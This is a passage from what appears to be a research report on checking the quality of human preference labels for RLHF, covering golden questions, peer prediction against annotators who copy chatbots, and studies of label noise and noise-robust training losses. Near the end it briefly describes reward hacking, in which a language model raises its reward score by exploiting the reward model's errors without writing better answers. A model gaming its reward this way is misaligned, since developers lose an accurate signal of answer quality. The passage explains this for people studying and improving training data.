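If annotators cared only about their average pay, a linear contract would reach the ideal with any number of checks. But the pay that depends on the checks has to be 2/c times the annotator's marginal cost of care, which is about twice that cost at c = 0.98 and 12.5 times at c = 0.16. To keep the total affordable, the fixed part of the pay may then have to be negative. Annotators could then owe the company money after an unlucky week, and few would sign such a contract.

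### Golden questions

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) draw two criteria for golden questions from this kind of theory. The correct answer must be certain, because an annotator's effort can't be judged from their choice on a pair that divides people evenly. The questions should also look like the ordinary tasks and come from the same distribution, because annotators who recognise them could take care on those questions and not on the rest.

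To find golden questions, the researchers have a reward model estimate the probability P that people prefer the first answer, and choose the pairs where P is furthest from ½. They suggest that experts check the result. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model matched the existing label for more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where P was furthest from ½. They recommend using a few tens of golden questions, up to about a hundred, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

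They then tested the second criterion on 90 Prolific workers, who chose the safer of two answers in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, which looked like all the others to half of the workers. For the rest, these two pairs contained a sentence that identified them as an attention check and gave the answer to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both right.

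| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: both golden answers right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: at least one wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better, as expected, but the evidence is thin. One wrong answer out of seven changes a person's accuracy by 14 points, so a four-point difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. The test also has only two questions, so a person who clicks at random passes it a quarter of the time.

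The figures measure how well the golden questions sort annotators, not whether they make annotators try harder. To test the effect on effort, the researchers would have to compare the average accuracy of everyone in each group, and preferably add a third group without golden questions.

The pairs the reward model is most certain about are likely to be easy, so a good score on them is weak evidence of care on a subtle legal question. If the model favours long answers, it will tend to select pairs in which the longer answer won, and annotators who judge by length will pass. A buyer could reduce this risk by including pairs in which an expert has found a definite error in the longer or more polished answer.

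### When a language model supplies the answer

An annotator who copies a chatbot's answers may do very well on golden questions. If the chatbot gets 99% of them right, the copier passes the 20-question test 99.9% of the time. She is also likely to pass checks that repeat questions if the chatbot gives stable answers. Both checks are designed to detect random answering, so they can miss copying.

Paying for accuracy also becomes less effective as models improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) examines tasks in which a person checks labels suggested by a model. It builds on a result by Bastani and Cachon that better models make it more expensive to keep people checking. Suppose careful checking takes effort the annotator values at $1 and always corrects a wrong suggestion. If the model is already right 80% of the time, checking changes the outcome on one item in five, so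 the reward for a correct label has to be at least $5. The minimum reward rises to $20 when the model is right 95% of the time, and to $100 at 99%.

The paper's remedy, sentinel auditing, ties the incentive to how often the company audits rather than to how accurate the model is. A company could get a similar effect simply by planting wrong suggestions in 5% of items and paying only for catching those. A reward of $20 per catch would then cover the cost of checking every item, however good the model became. For preference pairs, the planted suggestion would have to be clearly wrong, so the audit would again cover only pairs whose answers are certain.

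Peer prediction scores annotators without known answers, using how their choices relate to those of others who labelled the same items. Simple agreement is a poor score because it can reward laziness. Suppose 5% of comments are toxic and careful workers label 90% of all comments correctly. Two careful workers agree 82% of the time, but someone who marks everything "not toxic" agrees with a careful worker 86% of the time.

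A method called correlated agreement corrects this by taking how often two workers' answers match on the same question and subtracting how often they match on different questions. The lazy worker's answers match a careful worker's 86% of the time in both cases, so she scores zero. Two careful workers match 82% of the time on the same question and about 76% on different ones, so they score six points.

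If annotators are scored on how much more often they agree on the same items than on different ones, people who copy similar chatbots would still score well, because their labels are correlated. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the buyer label the items with a language model and make both comparisons only among items to which the model gave the same label. For example, on the pairs where the model prefers A, two careful annotators might each choose A 70% of the time, and match on 70% of the same pairs but only 58% of different ones, for a score of 12 points. A copier, who answers A every time, matches a careful annotator on 70% of pairs in both comparisons and scores zero. The score measures the information that annotators' labels have in common beyond what the model's labels contain.

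The method's strongest guarantee holds only if, once the buyer has a label from its own model, a cheater's copied label adds almost no information about the right answer or other copied labels. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five language models, including GPT-4, and found that it generally fails. Two runs of the same model still share information that a third run doesn't capture.

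When the buyer used the same model as the cheater, a weaker condition usually held, in which two people's labels shared more information after this adjustment than a person's label and a copied one, or two copied ones. This is enough to catch people who copy or guess on some items and answer honestly on the rest. It can miss someone who works out her own answer and then blends it with the chatbot's in a calculated way, though that would take more effort than honest work.

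The researchers tested the method on 3,459 social media comments, each rated by five Mechanical Turk workers, and on the 10,461 pairs in MultiPref. Because nobody knows who cheated in the real data, they replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or mostly gave the most common label. They again measured performance with AUROC, which here is the chance that a real annotator scores higher than a cheater.

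| How annotators are scored | Toxic comments | Preference pairs | Preference pairs, lowest tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 or less |
| Correlated agreement | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.43 or less |
| Agreement only where both differ from the model | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.45 or less |
| Statistical estimate of each person's error rates | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.41 or less |
| Correlated agreement among items with the same model label | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 or less |

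The advantage on preference pairs is large, and the older methods sometimes did worse than chance, ranking honest annotators below cheaters more often than not. But an honest annotator would still rank below a cheater 15% of the time, so a low score should lead to a review of the work rather than a closed account.

The test also favoured the method, because the buyer and the cheaters both used GPT-4. When the buyer doesn't know which chatbot annotators use, the researchers suggest calculating a score with each likely model and keeping the lowest. If every cheater uses a different model, or there are few cheaters, older methods can work better. Cost may be a bigger obstacle, since peer prediction needs several people to label the same pairs, and the standard set-up buys one label per pair.

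Zhang and colleagues warn that if language models become much better than people at a task, the method could reward mistakes that people share and the model doesn't make. For instance, if annotators favour long answers more than the model does, the method would treat that bias as valuable human information.

### Paying for agreement and honest minority views

Paying annotators for agreement gives those in the minority a reason to lie. Suppose annotators of the sleep pair earn $1 if their choice matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. Someone who prefers the single sentence earns 30 cents on average by saying so, and would earn 70 cents by choosing the plan. If all 30 people in the minority realise this and switch, the vote becomes 100 to 0. The reward model is then trained on a unanimous vote from a divided population, and no one can tell from the data that the payment scheme produced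 it.

Correlated agreement doesn't fix this. If colleagues' answers to different questions match half the time, an honest vote for the sentence scores 30 − 50 = −20 points and a false vote for the plan scores +20. The theory behind the method avoids the problem by assuming annotators are interchangeable, so each person's own view is the best clue to what others think. That assumption fails for people who know their taste is unusual.

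This may do little harm when annotators are extending the designers' judgement, as Coyne describes InstructGPT's labellers doing, but it would spoil a survey of what users like.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists Bayesian truth serum among the older payment schemes that could apply to RLHF. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the scheme rewards answers that prove more common than predicted. If annotators expect 20% to choose the sentence and 30% actually do, choosing it earns a positive score, ln(30/20) ≈ 0.41, while choosing the plan earns ln(70/80) ≈ −0.13. A minority view can therefore earn a positive score, but each pair requires many annotators, who must each answer two questions about it. The survey also notes that some annotators may have ideological motives. Methods that stop them from gaining by misreporting can make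 the final model worse.

Chatbot companies sometimes ask unpaid users to choose between two answers, but they can't check attention by inserting golden questions or repeats into a private conversation. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose estimating attention by generating one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who prefers it 62% of the time has an estimated attention level, η, of 0.6, because 0.62 = 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2. After 100 comparisons, that estimate is uncertain by almost 0.5 in either direction. A user who reads every answer but likes the weaker model's shorter style would also look inattentive, and the company would discard her choices.

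Repeated questions don't penalise minority views, because they compare each annotator's answers only with that annotator's earlier ones. Well-chosen golden questions rarely do, because few honest people would disagree with the expected answer. A vendor that wants to preserve minority views could base pay on these two checks and leave contested pairs out of the calculation. Annotators would then have no financial reason to hide an unusual preference, but they would also have little reason to think hard about any pair they recognised as contested.

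## What bad labels do to the trained model

The labels that get past a vendor's checks probably contain both random and systematic errors, which affect a model very differently.

### Random flips and borrowed choices

Suppose that a share p of careful annotators prefer answer A and that random mistakes reverse a share ε of all labels (the flip rate). The share of labels that favour A is then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

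If 90% of careful annotators prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped at random, 74% of the labels favour A. The score gap that best fits the labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. Random flips can't put the wrong answer ahead on average unless they reverse more than half of the labels, and annotators who all clicked at random would reverse only half.

Much of the damage can be invisible in the model's answers after RLHF. At β = 1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of A by 9 with clean labels and by 2.8 with the flipped ones. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 3.5 billion and 35,000. If the two answers started out equally likely, the model would then almost always give A with either set of labels.

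The main effect of random flips is that the developer needs more labels. A flip rate of ε multiplies response A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε. On pairs that divide people fairly evenly, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to measure the lead equally well. This is about 3 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

Labels copied from a chatbot can reverse the measured preference instead of averaging out. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but a language model picks A only 10% of the time. If annotators submit the model's choice for one label in five, A's share of the labels is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, which is a tie. If they copy more than that, most labels favor B.

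| Share of labels affected | Votes for A (and score gap) if flipped at random | Votes for A (and score gap) if copied from the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (0.41) | 60% (0.41) |
| 10% | 58% (0.32) | 55% (0.20) |
| 20% | 56% (0.24) | 50% (0) |
| 30% | 54% (0.16) | 45% (−0.20) |
| 40% | 52% (0.08) | 40% (−0.41) |

If the model picks A with probability g, the copied share that produces a tie is (p − ½)/(p − g). With g at 10%, copying half of the labels cancels a 90% majority, but copying only 11% cancels a 55% majority. The 10% figure is deliberately extreme, since chatbots often agree with people. If the model picked A 40% of the time, annotators would have to copy half of the labels to produce a tie on the 60–40 pair.

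### Training on labels with a known error rate

The standard experiment on noise rates is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs at chosen error rates of up to 50% and trained the smaller model on them with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

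The win rate is how often the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's. While the noise rate was below 30%, another ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of noise could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the win rate was still above 50%, so training still helped, but at 50% noise it made the model worse. The steep fall fits the arithmetic above, because a fixed dataset soon becomes far too small when each label carries little information.

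Gao and colleagues also varied the kind of error. Besides flipping labels uniformly, they simulated annotators who choose A with probability

σ((r_A − r_B)/γ)

where a higher γ makes choices more random and most errors fall on pairs with similar scores. In a third version, they added a random amount to each answer's score before comparing. At the same noise rate, the three kinds of error did similar harm. But none of them favoured long answers or a particular chatbot's taste, so this result doesn't extend to errors that annotators share.

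Raising β or the dropout rate (the share of the network randomly switched off during training) didn't repair the damage and sometimes made it worse. Filtering was more useful. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores were far enough apart to imply at least an 80% chance of preferring the better answer. This removed more than half the data but still improved the model when errors were concentrated on close pairs. It didn't help against uniform flips, which are just as common on clear pairs. However, the filter used the same reward model that defined the right answers. A developer has only an imperfect estimate of those scores and should expect a smaller benefit.

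Careful annotators can still produce a high noise rate. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the researchers drew 300,000 labels at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% differed from the noise-free labels. The scaling trend predicted by their theory persisted with a slightly looser fit, and they suspect that the noise needs more comparisons to average out. Reward-model training is designed for labels of this kind. When people split 66 to 34 on a pair, about a third of honest labels count as "wrong". Gao and colleagues cite noise rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers' preferences, but some of that noise may also come from honest minority choices.

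### Swapped labels in Anthropic's data

Wu, who showed that annotators often miss a swapped answer, also tested what reversed labels do to reward models. Wu reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random in the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, then trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The main measure was the margin, the average amount by which a reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one on 8,552 test pairs.

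According to a fitted curve, the smaller model's margin completes half its decline when 16.3% of labels are swapped, and the larger model's when 32.6% are. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, changed much less.

| Labels swapped at random | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

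A halved margin is not necessarily a serious problem, because the reward model can still rank pairs correctly. By the flip formula, the gap halves at a flip rate of about 19% for a 90–10 pair and 25% for a closely divided pair. If every gap halved, the developer could restore the same final model by halving β. Wu's two halfway points lie on either side of these values. The larger model seems to tolerate more flipped labels, but the two models also differ in architecture, so size may not be the reason.

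The small fall in accuracy, on the other hand, probably understates the harm, because the test labels contain errors too. Wu infers 10–15% noise in HH-RLHF from the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. That looks low, because by the earlier calculation, 63% agreement corresponds to an annotator error rate of about 25%. At that rate, a reward model that is right on a share a of pairs would appear to be right on 0.25 + 0.5a of them, so a measured fall of 4.5 points would correspond to a true fall of nine.

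Other measurements also show more damage than accuracy does. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller reward model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on unswapped labels, and with 30% swapped it ranked 20% differently. Some of this is ordinary variation, since two models trained on the same labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 without swaps to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Random annotator mistakes can therefore strengthen a systematic bias toward longer answers, presumably because length counts for more when the labels contain less information about quality.

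To test whether worse reward models choose worse answers, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wu generated 64 answers for each of 200 prompts and used the reward model trained on unswapped labels to judge the selections. Picking by the unswapped model's scores improved the result by 0.335 on the judge's scale, compared with picking at random. The improvement shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50%. The 0.335 may overstate the improvement, since a reward model trained on the same labels did both the picking and the judging.

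At every level of corruption, the reward model's score for its chosen answer rose with N, the number of answers it chose from. Any scoring rule would produce this rise, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, although Wu describes it as an illusion of optimisation. It still shows why developers shouldn't treat a rising reward as evidence of better answers.

The damage also depended heavily on which labels Wu swapped. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, and the smaller one ranked 40% of test pairs differently. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed only 23% of the rankings. Annotators are most likely to be unsure about pairs with small margins, but an unsure annotator who guesses at random reverses only half of them on average, while Wu reversed them all. The test is closer to the effect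 of a shared bias that decides the choice whenever two answers seem about equally good.

Developers could detect much of this corruption if they had clean labels for comparison, but they rarely do. When a reward model trained on the unswapped labels served as the reference, a standard statistical test detected 10% corruption in 64% of trials and 20% corruption in all of them.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

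Gao and colleagues and Wu found fairly similar results, with modest losses up to about 30% random noise and no useful signal at 50%. Gao and colleagues stress that training can help even with 45% noise, while Wu stresses that the margin can halve when a sixth of labels are bad. Most of this contrast comes from how they measured the losses.

| | Gao and colleagues | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Language model, 770 million parameters | Reward models, 86 million and 2 billion parameters |
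| Task | Writing summaries and helpful replies | Ranking answers from HH-RLHF |
| Source of the correct label | Another reward model's scores | Anthropic's annotators |
| Errors before adding noise | None, by definition | 10–15%, by Wu's estimate |
| Main measure | Win rate against the starting model | Average score margin |
| Errors on close pairs | More frequent than on clear pairs | All of the closest 30% reversed |

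The flip rates in the two studies also aren't directly comparable. If a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels were already wrong, swapping 16.3% of them would raise the total to about 33%, above the range where Gao and colleagues found small losses. The last row helps explain why errors on close pairs did no extra harm in one study and so much in the other. Gao's simulated annotators still chose the better answer more than half the time, even on the closest pairs.

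Some researchers replace labels with arbitrary ones, which do about half the damage of reversed ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half of a reward model's training labels arbitrary, and the model scored 0.757 on RewardBench, compared with 0.843 without added noise. That amount of noise is closer to a 25% flip rate than to a 50% one. Shifting the labels systematically had little effect, with scores between 0.808 and 0.846. This may be reassuring about vendors whose annotators use "better" where others use "slightly better". It is less reassuring about annotators who prefer long answers, since a reward model can learn to recognise length.

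Errors in expert-written answer keys may be harder to tolerate. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the share of incorrect annotations rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30%. Even 10% noise shortened the model's answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 1,343 tokens to 1,267. Every improved training algorithm did 3.1% to 7.3% worse with 50% noise than the standard algorithm did with clean data. Wu's reward models also lost some accuracy at 10% noise, so answer keys aren't unique in lacking a safe level of error. But wrong keys may be common, since they tend to be concentrated among the problems a model fails.

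### Correcting for noise during training

If the developer knows the flip rate, it can in principle remove the effect of random flips from the training loss. Let ℓ(z) = −ln σ(z) be the usual loss, where z is the score gap in favour of the answer that the label records as better. The noise-corrected version, known as rDPO when the scores come from DPO, is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss, averaged over correct and flipped labels, equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. For the pair where flips reduced a 90% majority to 74%, the correction at ε = 0.2 brings the best-fitting gap back to 2.20.

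This works only if the assumed flip rate is right and applies equally to every pair. If the true rate is 10%, the labels on the same pair favour A 82% of the time. A developer that assumes 20% would in effect conclude that 103% of careful annotators prefer A, and no finite score gap would minimise the loss. If it assumes 10% when the true rate is 20%, it recovers a gap of only 1.39. Estimates of the flip rate in real datasets are far too imprecise to rule out errors of this size.

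The rDPO correction also makes training more sensitive to individual labels. Plain DPO adjusts the model in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice, so the adjustment almost stops once the model agrees with the label. As Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *When Human Preferences Flip*, rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to 1 − P, where ε is the flip rate. This adds 0.33 at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at 40%, so training keeps pushing the model towards every recorded label, including the wrong ones. These errors cancel out with unlimited data, but may not in a dataset of ordinary size.

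Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that doesn't need the flip rate. They use functions for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K, such as 1/(1 + e^z). With flipped labels, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

which has its lowest point in the same place as the clean loss, whatever ε is, provided it is below one half.

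The drawback is that the loss recovers only which answer should score higher, not by how much. On the sleep pair, where 70% of annotators chose the plan and 30% did not, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is infinite, as if everyone had chosen the plan. A method that is robust to random mistakes can therefore treat an honest minority as noise.

The researchers tested both methods by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs with some labels flipped at random. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers with reference answers. Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on the content of each pair, including its length, and tested models with 1, 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their own method estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from such features and includes it in the loss. The table shows results at a 40% flip rate.

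| Test | Plain DPO | rDPO | Best new method in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, HH-RLHF: win rate | 79.6% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback: win rate | 55.5% | 55.2% | 60.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, 1 billion parameters, UltraFeedback: accuracy | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, 8 billion parameters, UltraFeedback: accuracy | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |

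In the first two tests, rDPO did essentially no better than plain DPO, even though Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. With content-dependent flips, rDPO fell below chance on the 1-billion-parameter model. It did help in some cases, such as on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected answers are easy to tell apart. There, a content-dependent flip rate of only 10% cut plain DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%, while rDPO reached 83%.

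That collapse at 10% is the strongest evidence here that the type of error can matter more than its rate. Xu and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs with particular features, so the model could learn the reversal as a pattern. Their own method kept a win rate of 89%, but it had an advantage because it was designed to detect flips that depend on length, and they had made length one of the causes. The method uses the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference, but not which answer is longer. From those features alone, it can learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ a lot, but not that annotators consistently favour the longer answer.

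The symmetric loss doesn't solve this problem either. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers one model's answers. That annotator is wrong every time the favoured model gives the worse answer, but the paper's proof requires every error rate to be below 50%.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, give less weight to fragile preference pairs. During training, they shift the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average preference margin in a batch, then reduce the influence of the pairs whose own margins shrink most. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, flipped labels made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs whose influence was reduced most, compared with 16.9% of the fifth reduced least. The method therefore puts somewhat less weight on bad labels, but about 70% of the pairs in the most reduced fifth were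 labeled correctly.

The researchers also flipped labels so that short answers tended to win. Once such flips reached 20%, Dr.DPO, an existing method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. Their own method remained the most accurate in that test.

On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the new method's advantage is harder to attribute to robustness. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, here with an adjustment for length. When 20% of the preference labels were flipped at random, the new method's score fell from 35.7% to 27.8%, while the score of SimPO, an ordinary method that resembles DPO, fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. The new method was ahead in both cases but lost slightly more points. The model scored 17.1% before preference training, so the flips removed more than 40% of each method's improvement.

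### From simulated errors to commercial labels

All of these experiments simulate annotators' errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual procedure of swapping the labels on a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs, as a stand-in for annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random swaps simulate misplaced clicks reasonably well, but they are a poor model of two people who want different kinds of answer, a tired annotator who judges by length, or several people who consult the same chatbot. Commercial data may contain all of these at once, and Gao and colleagues did not combine the three kinds of noise they tested.

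The models trained on noisy preferences in the runs described here are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, while Wu puts production reward models at 7 to 70 billion or more. Larger models may tolerate more random noise, but Wu points out that they may learn subtler shortcuts that hide the damage. If so, a large model could tolerate careless annotation and still accurately reproduce the biases that annotators share.

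Best-of-N selection and a single round of DPO are milder tests than full RLHF, which repeatedly updates the language model using the reward model's scores. Pan and colleagues argue that this process amplifies errors, because the language model can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes without writing better answers. But developers of the most advanced models also use filtering, automatic checks and other training data, which may limit the effect of any one vendor's labels.

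No public study has measured how errors in a commercial vendor's labels affect a frontier model. A developer could test this on a smaller scale by having trusted experts relabel part of a vendor's delivery and comparing reward models trained on the two sets of labels. The result would reflect the vendor's real mix of errors, including any that nobody has thought to simulate.
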